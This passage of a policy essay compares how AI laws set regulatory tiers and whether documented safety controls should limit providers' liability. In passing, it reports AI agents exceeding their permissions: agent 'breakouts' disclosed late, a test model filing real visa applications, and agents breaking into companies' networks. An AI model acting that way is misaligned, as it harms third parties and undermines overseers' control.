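|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Catastrophes, such as a major cyberattack | Compute is easy to estimate early; tests are hard and come later | Stay just under the compute threshold, or test half-heartedly | Compute covers expensive failures and misses small specialised models |
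| Business model | Harm that a company profits from, such as a lonely user's dependence | Prices are easy to see; product categories are disputed | Relabel the product, or give it away and sell something else | Covers harmless paid tools and misses dangerous free ones |
| User base | Common injuries | Fairly easy for an app, hard for a model inside other products | Choose a narrow definition of a user | Covers popular, harmless tools and misses dangerous ones with few users |
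| Market impact | One fault spreading through many businesses | Customers are easy to count; dependence is not | Sell through a few resellers | Covers trivial tools that many firms use and misses a hospital's only supplier |

A provider's business model is more useful for deciding which duties it owes than how many it owes. A company of any size that earns more when people talk to its chatbot for longer should have to check whether users are becoming dependent on the chatbot.

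Market impact is the hardest of the four to measure. A provider that sells its model to three cloud companies, which resell it to 30,000 businesses, could report only three customers. Counting the businesses would fix the undercount but wouldn't show how many of them could quickly switch to another model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends in detail the use of training compute to set thresholds. Researchers had found that models trained with more compute make fewer errors in predicting text, which usually goes with greater capability. A company can estimate how much compute it will use before training starts, so it knows its duties in time to prepare. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms.

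Outsiders can check compute too. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year, which a company could hardly hide from the data centre's owner.

Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to use training compute as a first filter to find models that deserve testing, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. Even this filter misses some specialised models. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still put it in the upper tier because of its capabilities. California's law gives regulators no equivalent power.

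### What happens to a fixed threshold in two years

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Over two years that is 13 × 13, or 169-fold, so a job that cost $50,000 would cost $296. If the training compute needed for a given capability fell equally fast, a company could match a model that once took 10^26 operations with 10^26 ÷ 169, or about 5.9 × 10^23, which is far below even the EU's threshold.

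However, Roodman and Bye measured the price of running models, which can fall for reasons unrelated to training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year, and attributes the fall to competition and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. A company can even lower its running costs by using more training compute, if it trains a smaller model on more data. By the 6 × N × D formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, while training one with 25 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24, or 50% more. The smaller model might perform about as well and would cost roughly a quarter as much to run.

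Estimates of how fast the required training compute falls vary widely. The blog post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a high rate, which commenters disputed. The table applies three rates to a model that originally took 10^26 operations to train.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (the earlier example) | 1.1 × 10^25 |
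| 13-fold (if it matched the fall in price) | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold (the disputed estimate) | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 400, so legislators can't rely on a formula that lowers the threshold automatically. An official would have to compare the threshold with test results regularly.

Meanwhile, the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate, a leading company that trained a model with 10^26 operations would use 1.6 × 10^27 two years later, and many companies behind it would also have passed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models while still missing some that it should cover.

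Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger. If legislators worry that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the threshold should fall, because a pathogen is just as deadly when a cheap model helped make it. If they worry about unfamiliar risks in the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the frontier advances. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases, although its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, recommends that Congress allow reductions.

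### Distillation and extra thinking time

In distillation, a company trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model can keep much of the larger one's performance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that this separates capability from the original training run.

Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 20 billion parameters. Training the small model takes about 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10^24, at roughly two operations per parameter for each token. The EU AI Act's recitals count both, while the FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the compute used to write training data. The EU's method therefore gives a total about 18 times higher. That total is still below 10^25 because neither law adds the compute used to train the large model.

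Companies can also improve a model's answers by letting it work for longer on each question. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was the first prominent "reasoning" model of this kind. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared existing compute thresholds and found that none attached duties to the computation done when a model is used.

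*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many techniques for using extra computation reach a plateau, so an old model given 100,000 times its usual computation might waste most of it. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. But almost all leading companies have adopted reasoning, so the lower threshold could soon become the only one that matters, and it would cover many more firms.

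Adding up all the computation that users consume would be worse, because the total would mostly measure popularity. A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. A recipe chatbot that runs on this model and writes 580 billion tokens a month uses about 2.3 × 10^23 operations in that month. A hacking agent that runs on the same model and writes 10 million tokens while breaking into a bank uses 4 × 10^18, or about 1/58,000 as much.

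### Testing capability directly

A regulator could instead test whether the agent can break into the bank. Such tests measure the danger more directly than compute does, but they have three weaknesses as a trigger for a higher tier.

The first is timing, because a company can run the full tests only after much of the training is done, and by then a thief could already steal the model.

A company could also stay out of the upper tier by not looking for dangerous abilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls this a perverse incentive, particularly because the public relies on developers for most of its information about these risks.

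The third is that experts do not agree on the tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Results also depend on how much effort a test allows. If a model completes 30% of hacking tasks in ten minutes and 55% in ten hours, a 50% threshold means little unless the law specifies the time allowed.

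The two-step approach suggested earlier, in which compute determines who must test and the results determine any further duties, would solve most of these problems, because a company couldn't avoid its duties by not finding out what its model can do. Heim and Koessler would also let regulators require precautions above a compute threshold and lift them if tests showed they were unnecessary, which would reduce the burden of including a harmless model by mistake.

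*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that the EU AI Act already places a model in the upper tier only if it actually poses a systemic risk, so near-perfect safeguards could keep a very capable model out. This reading would reward good controls, but it conflicts with the Commission's guidelines, which require a provider's argument for keeping a model out to rest on its capabilities. The Commission's approach seems better, because a thief who stole the model could remove the safeguards.

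### Regulating the company by its spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the tier on the company rather than the model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball's draft statute, mentioned earlier, applied the same $1 billion threshold to spending over three years.

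They have good reasons for this. A rival might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its security, and neither danger is specific to one model. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A law that covers the company also doesn't have to define a "new" model, which is difficult when companies constantly adjust their existing ones. The company could instead report regularly on any dangerous abilities it finds in its systems.

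Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since companies change more slowly than models. But the companies' spending has changed quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even with salaries added, Anthropic, already a leading developer, might have fallen below a $1 billion threshold in 2023.

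A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by counting affiliates.

A more serious objection, raised in *The California Report*, is that small organisations can build influential models. The report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek and warns against ordinary measures of company size, such as the number of employees. Spending on AI research is a better measure, but it would still miss a firm that cheaply copied a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if such abilities spread widely.

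That could happen quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Heavy duties for the leading companies may therefore give everyone else only about a year to prepare for a new danger. That time could still be useful if companies had to share what their tests found.

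### Four providers under four laws

The table shows where four hypothetical providers fall under current laws and under the FRONTIER Act as introduced. Spending figures cover the last three years.

| Provider | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich lab: 5 × 10^26 operations, $20 billion in yearly revenue, $30 billion in AI spending, 90 million EU users of its chatbot's web search | Upper tier | Upper tier | Highest of three tiers | Very large search engine |
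| Lab with no revenue: 2 × 10^26 operations, $2 billion in AI spending, nothing released | Probably no duties yet | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Image app: 60 million EU users, built on another firm's model | Not a model provider, but has duties for its app | Not covered | Not covered | Outside the top tier unless users can share images publicly |
| Non-profit: 3 × 10^25 operations, gives away its model's weights, budget of $100 million a year | Upper tier | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

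The laws agree only about the rich lab, which passes every threshold.

The EU and American laws treat the non-profit differently because the EU's compute threshold is lower and its open-source exemption does not extend to the upper tier. Both approaches have drawbacks: the EU may impose expensive duties on a model that is no longer near the frontier, while the American laws do not cover a release that nobody can withdraw.

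The lab with no revenue may have one of the most capable models in the world but has few duties under any of the four laws until it releases something. *Congress moves at tech pace* gives a real example of such a company, Safe Superintelligence, which was reportedly valued at $32 billion.

The image app has enough users for the Digital Services Act's top tier, but the act does not cover a tool that only makes images privately. The app could enter the tier if it added a public gallery and enough people used the gallery. The EU's labelling rules and its ban on nudification tools apply either way.

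### Small firms and the cost of crossing a threshold

Suppose a yearly audit costs $3 million, or 0.015% of the rich lab's revenue. A company that had just entered the FRONTIER Act's second tier might have revenue of only $17 million a year, and the audit would take 18% of it. But the company would also have spent at least $333 million a year on AI, so the audit would add less than 1% to its AI spending. The same audit could ruin a four-person firm that entered a tier because its app became popular, so duties based on user numbers should begin with cheaper requirements, such as keeping a record of complaints.

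A threshold also gives companies a reason to stop just below it. A company that planned a run of 1.04 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, using 5% less compute, and would barely notice the difference. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are hard to evade because a company that uses less compute gets a weaker model, but this deters mainly large reductions. A company might also dispute which operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for instance, whether a company must count part of a run twice if the run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. *Beyond Training* lists further ways to stay below a threshold, including reusing parts of existing models.

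Legislators can discourage such tactics by adding duties in steps, so that no single step is expensive enough to justify much effort to avoid it. For example, a company might have to notify the regulator at 5 × 10^25 operations, run basic tests at 10^26, and hire an outside auditor only if the tests found something worrying.

Khan calls audits and tests before release a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier tier. If these cost only a few million dollars, the expense is small compared with the cost of computing, which for Anthropic is now more than $100 million a day. Delay could protect incumbents more than the expense does. A start-up that waits two months for an auditor may have nothing to sell in the meantime, while an established company can keep selling its previous model. Large companies could also benefit from helping to design the tests. Public funding for evaluators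 and firm deadlines for their work would help start-ups more than a small reduction in paperwork.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a sufficiently high spending threshold reduces the pressure for the market to consolidate into a few large companies, because it exempts small ones. This argument is convincing for rules on catastrophic risk, but it would be a bad reason to exempt a small app from checking whether its image editor undresses people in photos.

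### One tier or several

A legislature could combine the triggers into a single tier, but which providers it covered would depend on whether they had to meet all the triggers or only one. If the top tier required both 10^26 operations and 45 million users, it would include only the rich lab. If either were enough, it would also include the image app and the lab with no revenue. That lab would then have to assess risks to users it didn't have, and the app would have to write a plan against biological weapons for a model it couldn't retrain.

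A regulator could set the tier by weighing all the facts together, as the Commission does when it designates a model. That makes some sense for systemic risk, which increases with both a model's capabilities and its reach, according to a recital quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). But a provider could not easily predict its tier, and a single tier would still impose the same duties for different dangers.

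Separate triggers would fit the four providers better.

| Trigger | Duties | Who would have them |
|---|---|---|
| High training compute or AI spending | Test for catastrophic abilities, protect the model from theft, report incidents, including those from internal use | Both labs; the non-profit if the compute threshold were as low as the EU's |
| Many users | Look for common injuries, record complaints, correct faults | The rich lab and the image app |
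| A risky feature, at any size | Have a working safeguard before release | The image app |
| Many dependent businesses | Warn customers about faults and major changes | The rich lab, and perhaps the firm that supplies the app's model |

Using "or" in the first row covers the lab with no revenue. It could also cover a large company that spends heavily on ordinary AI, so the spending test should count only research on advanced general-purpose models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

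The main disadvantage of separate triggers is complexity, because the rich lab would have four sets of duties and a start-up would have to check four thresholds instead of one. A single register and a common form for test results would remove much of the duplication. Separate triggers would give companies less reason to game the thresholds, because a company that stayed just below the compute threshold would avoid only the duties about catastrophes and would still have to deal with its users' complaints.

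## When documented controls should limit liability

A provider that has met every duty in its tier can still lose a lawsuit, because compliance is usually only evidence of care. The argument for giving it more protection has five premises:

1. The law does not make clear how much care an AI provider must take.
2. This uncertainty discourages companies from releasing useful products and keeping candid records.
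3. Legal protection would give companies a reason to adopt safety controls.
4. Those controls would reduce harm.
5. Injured people would be no worse off.

### Uncertain liability, releases and records

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who must pay for damage a rogue agent does, or how careful its developer must be. The provider in the dieting case cannot know whether a jury would expect 1,000 test conversations about fasting or 100,000.

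Other areas of negligence law were also unclear at first, and courts clarified them case by case. A statute passed now might fix the standard of care before anyone knows which controls work. It might not make the law clearer either, since a court could find "substantial compliance" with the NIST framework as hard to define as "reasonable care".

But courts are slow, and a provider may replace its model several times before an appeals court rules on the first version. A legislature could set a few precise rules sooner and let them expire after five years, when judges will know more. It could set those rules without limiting the liability of companies that follow them, however, so uncertainty alone is a better argument for clear duties than for a safe harbour.

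Fear of liability can also keep a useful product off the market. Suppose a free medical chatbot saves its users $20 million a year and earns its provider $3 million from advertising, but causes $5 million of injuries despite every reasonable precaution. In theory, the provider would not have to pay for those injuries under a negligence rule. If it expects juries to hold it liable anyway, it may withdraw a product that does $18 million more good than harm each year. A safe harbour might persuade it to keep offering the chatbot, but a loosely written one would also keep dangerous chatbots on the market.

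Some evidence suggests that companies are reluctant to share bad news. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. This is consistent with Ramakrishnan's concern about liability, but the companies may have feared bad publicity just as much, and a safe harbour would not protect them from that.

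Even where the law requires a company to run tests, some protection for candid records could be useful, because the law cannot make engineers write frankly about the results.

### Whether protection rewards the right controls

Doctors in Oregon who had followed a guideline usually won anyway, so a safe harbour would have added little for them. But it could save an AI provider a lot in legal costs. If the provider faced twenty similar suits that cost $3 million each to defend, a safe harbour that ended fifteen of them at the start would save up to $45 million.

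A company will choose the cheapest controls that limit its liability, and these may not make anyone safer. Employers' anti-harassment procedures are a discouraging example. For AI, legislators could ask for proof that a control works. A provider could run the same 10,000 test conversations with and without a filter to measure how much the filter reduces dangerous answers, at least in tests.

Even a control that works can earn too much protection, because a company that is already immune has little reason to do more.

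### Two providers and two controls

The economist Steven Shavell showed in the 1980s that liability gives a company too little reason to be careful if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. His reasoning also helps explain what a safe harbour would do.

Suppose an AI agent has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. Control A, a set of tests before release, costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 6%. Adding control B, monitoring after release, costs another $2 million and cuts the chance further, to 3%. Under full liability, the provider must pay for any harm, no matter how careful it was. The table shows expected costs in millions of dollars.

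| | No controls | A only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the controls | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Expected harm | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Cost to a rich provider under full liability | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Cost to a rich provider if A earns immunity | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Cost to a provider with $30 million under full liability | 3 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Cost to a provider with $30 million if A earns immunity | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Under full liability, a provider that can pay for the whole disaster adopts both controls, at a total cost of $7 million. If A alone earns immunity, the provider adopts only A, saves $5 million and leaves victims with $6 million of uncompensated expected harm.

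The poorer provider can lose only $30 million, so a 10% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of $3 million. Control A costs $2 million but would reduce that loss by only $1.2 million, so under full liability the provider adopts neither control. If adopting A brings immunity, the provider adopts it, because spending $2 million then removes the entire $3 million expected loss. Immunity can therefore make rich providers less careful and poor ones more careful.

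Requiring both controls for immunity would not solve this. The rich provider would adopt both, but the poorer one would go back to adopting neither, since $4 million is more than $3 million. A law could require more of larger companies, as Texas does for data security, but it would have to sort them by ability to pay rather than number of employees.

A direct duty to adopt A, with no immunity, would do better. The poorer provider would have to run the tests, and the rich one would still add B, because spending another $2 million would cut its expected liability by $3 million. The table shows how much expected harm would go uncompensated under each rule, in millions of dollars.

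| Rule | Rich provider's victims | Poorer provider's victims |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability | 0 | 7 |
| Immunity for adopting A | 6 | 6 |
| Duty to adopt A, plus full liability | 0 | 4.2 |

Immunity slightly helps the poorer provider's victims, because a lower risk of disaster is worth more to them than the right to sue a company that cannot pay. The direct duty helps them more, because it lowers the risk by the same amount and still lets them claim whatever the company has.

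The drawback of a duty is that someone has to enforce it. The poorer provider would save $0.8 million by skipping the tests. If a regulator caught one violator in four, the fine would have to exceed $3.2 million to make skipping them unprofitable, more than three times the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. A safe harbour needs fewer inspectors, because a company that wants protection has to provide the proof itself. This is probably the best reason to prefer a safe harbour where regulators are weak, but it applies mainly to companies that could not pay for the harm they risk.

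Legislators could also cap the rich provider's damages instead of granting it immunity. If adopting A capped damages at $80 million, the provider would expect to pay $6.8 million with A alone and $6.4 million with both controls, so it would still add B. Any cap above about $67 million would work. In practice, nobody knows the chance of a disaster precisely enough to choose such a figure, but the example shows why a partial limit does less harm than immunity.

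### Negligence or strict liability

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, partly because it takes more account of benefits that developers cannot charge for. Under negligence, the provider of the free medical chatbot would have to take every reasonable precaution but would not have to pay for the remaining $5 million of injuries. He would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A business could then sue if an agent emptied its accounts, even if nobody was physically hurt.

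Liability can discourage companies from investigating risks, so Ramakrishnan also wants the government or neutral experts to ensure that they do. This is a good argument against relying on an optional safe harbour, because a company that suspected its tests would reveal a serious danger could decline to take part.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that the campaign group wrote for state legislatures, would make documented controls irrelevant to liability for the worst disasters. It declares the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, a category that courts have traditionally used for activities such as blasting with explosives. A developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would be liable "without regard to fault" if a frontier model caused one of the following:

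- at least 100 deaths, or at least 500 substantial injuries or illnesses
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whatever it cost.

The deaths and injuries can come from one event or add up over twelve months. If 100 people killed themselves in a year because of one developer's chatbots, their families would not have to prove carelessness. Under Illinois SB 3444, the developer might have claimed immunity for the same deaths. But the family of the first person to die would not know which rule applied until the hundredth death. The earlier chlorine leak, which killed 12 people and seriously injured 118, falls below both thresholds but would probably still qualify because a water treatment plant is critical infrastructure.

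The bill covers every frontier developer that contributed to the model, including the maker of a base model that another company fine-tuned or distilled. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Deployers would be exempt, though victims could still sue them under other laws. A developer could not use a contract to make its customers pay instead.

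Controls would still matter in smaller cases under a companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026). The bill sets out factors for deciding whether a model is defective, and the Future of Life Institute's one-page summary (2026) lists human control mechanisms among them.

Strict liability makes companies bear the cost of the dangers they create, and it also makes candid records less risky to keep. If a company must pay whether or not it was careless, a record of a failed test matters less to the outcome of the case, although it might help prove what caused the harm or justify punitive damages.

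However, the catastrophe bill does not require developers to carry insurance, and strict liability does little to deter a company that cannot pay. Under strict liability, a provider of the same agent with $45 million to lose would face an expected cost of $4.5 million with no controls, $4.7 million with A and about $5.4 million with both, so it would adopt neither. If a negligence rule instead required both controls, the provider could spend $4 million on them and owe nothing after a disaster, so it would adopt both. Victims' expected uncompensated harm would also fall from $5.5 million to $3 million.

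Shavell also found that a negligence rule generally keeps companies careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does. This advantage depends on juries knowing what reasonable care is, which is unclear for AI.

Insurance would reduce this problem under either rule. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for the frontier companies. Because the companies' own money would be at stake, they would have a reason to enforce common standards and review one another's incidents. But they would also share an interest in keeping those standards affordable, so an outside regulator would still be useful.

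The AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill on defective AI systems, would also let a deployer ask to leave a lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The dieting firm would therefore remain a second source of compensation if its provider went bankrupt.

### The CLAIM Act and other bills on AI agents

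On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, carried by Targeted News Service). The draft concerns harm that AI agents cause, and would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

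A third party might be a company whose network an agent breaks into. It has no contract with the provider and could never read the model's documentation or change its settings. It may also have lost only money, which negligence law often doesn't compensate. The draft would complement the FRONTIER Act, which leaves such lawsuits to ordinary tort law.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. The liability would be criminal as well as civil (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal liability makes records riskier to keep, because an employee who writes down a warning may be creating evidence for a prosecutor.

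The Trump administration also favours liability, though as an alternative to new safety rules. Eastland names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who think existing liability laws would work better. Bessent has rejected the idea that the government should shield AI companies from responsibility, calling it "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough for this purpose.

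### Protection for companies that report incidents

A narrower safe harbour would protect a company for reporting an incident rather than for preventing one. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's real website after a practice form failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the White House's AI task force then told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. The task force warned that it would not tolerate delays, but its statement offered nothing to companies that reported promptly.

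In November the task force discussed how to let operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences, according to an administration spokesperson cited by Reuters. The discussion concerned companies that suffer attacks, not AI developers whose models carry them out.

A White House memo dated 7 December is broader. Citing Bloomberg, Stan (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* that agencies have a year to encourage companies to report cyber incidents that no law requires them to disclose, and to propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring. Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they reported. The memo does not itself change anyone's liability. An agency could waive its own fines much more easily than it could stop a victim from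 suing under state law.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies some protection for sharing threat data, but reports differ on whether that protection is still in force. Stan writes that it lapsed in January, while Reuters reported in November that the law would expire in December.

Voluntary reports matter because the compulsory rules have gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

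Waiving a fine may not be enough to make a provider report an incident. Suppose a provider discovers that its agent has broken into three companies, each of which lost $2 million. There is a 30% chance that somebody else will find out. If the provider reports the incident, it faces a $1 million fine and $6 million in damages. If it stays silent, its expected cost is 30% of $7 million, or $2.1 million. Waiving the fine reduces the cost of reporting only to $6 million.

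Waiving the damages as well would make reporting cheap, but the three companies would bear the loss. A penalty for concealment would be fairer, but it would have to exceed $13 million here because the provider would have only a 30% chance of paying it. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines could reach that amount in about two weeks.

American aviation offers a useful model. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could stop the regulator from fining a company on the basis of its own prompt report, while leaving victims free to obtain the original logs and sue. Companies would then have less reason to hide near misses, which can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

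### The conditions compared

Seven features largely determine whether a safe harbour rewards real care. The table compares how earlier laws and bills handled each.

| Feature | Stricter version | More lenient version |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of practice | US copyright law: a service must carry out its policy | RISE Act: accurate documents are enough |
| Outside checking | SB 813 as first proposed: a private body certifies | SB 3444: the developer decides whether to involve outsiders |
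| Link between control and harm | Maine: the doctor followed the guideline with this patient | SB 3444: one general protocol covers every kind of critical harm |
| Knowledge of danger | US copyright law: a host must act promptly once it knows | SB 813 as first proposed: only intentional misconduct removes the defence |
| Expiry | RISE Act: new documents within 30 days of a new version | SB 3444: the protocol binds the developer only until release |
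| Strength of protection | Colorado's 2024 Act: evidence can overturn a presumption | SB 3444: immunity |
| Compensation for victims | Texas's data-breach law: victims keep ordinary damages | RISE Act: a patient may have nobody to sue |

The most important condition is that the provider prove it carried out the control. The burden should fall on the provider because it holds the logs. In the worked example, a provider that could gain immunity by pretending to have run the tests would spend nothing, and victims would face the full $10 million of expected harm without compensation. One lapse should not be enough to lose the defence, though it might be in Utah.

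Outside checking makes false or selective records harder to produce. The checker could choose a few controls at random, repeat the tests and compare the results with the provider's log. It need not certify the whole model, which would be slow and expensive. A small firm could send its results to a regulator on the day of each test, which would at least prevent it from rewriting them after an injury.

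The required link between control and harm is harder to define. If the provider in the dieting case had tested only for help with weapons, those tests should not protect it against a claim by the user who collapsed. But if the law demanded a test for the exact situation, a person on insulin asking about a three-day fast, almost no provider would qualify, and the defence would help as rarely as Maine's does. A sensible middle course would be to require proof that the control had reduced a category of harm, such as dangerous medical advice.

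Protection should end if the provider does not act promptly on a danger it knows about, as in the example of the tested Grok filter. But if any internal message about a danger ended the protection, managers would tell engineers not to write such messages. The provider should therefore keep its protection if it investigated the warning and recorded a sensible reason for its decision. A court should also treat the provider as knowing what it would have learned by running the complaints system it had promised, so that it does not benefit from leaving complaints unread.

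A provider's protection should expire based on how the product changes as well as how much time has passed. A provider could rerun its automated tests after every update and keep its protection if the results were no worse. A new ability, such as access to users' medical records, should require a new assessment. The safe harbour statute should also expire unless the legislature renews it. One of the main arguments for the statute is that the standard of care is unclear, and that argument will weaken as courts decide cases.

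A rebuttable presumption is the strength of protection that best fits the argument. In the worked example, a rich provider that adopts only A would have to pay if victims overturned the presumption, for instance by showing that monitoring would have cost $2 million and prevented $3 million of expected harm. If adding B would protect the provider from liability, it will add B as long as victims would have more than a one-in-three chance of overturning the presumption, because a third of $6 million is the $2 million that B costs. Victims need the provider's records to have that chance, so if a court applied the presumption before they could obtain them, it would work much like immunity.

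A legislature that wants to give providers stronger protection could separate compensation from fault. Congress did this for childhood vaccines in 1986. A tax on each dose pays for a fund that compensates injured people without requiring proof of carelessness, and manufacturers have broad protection from lawsuits.

An AI fund that charged every provider the same amount would give them no reason to add control B. If the charge reflected each product's risk, the provider in the example would pay $6 million with A alone and $3 million with both controls, so spending $2 million on B would again be worthwhile. The poorer provider would then face a total cost of $7 million for an agent it could previously have released at an expected cost of $3 million. If the agent could not earn $7 million, the company would probably withdraw it. That would be a loss to the public only if the agent gave people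 large benefits that the company could not charge for.
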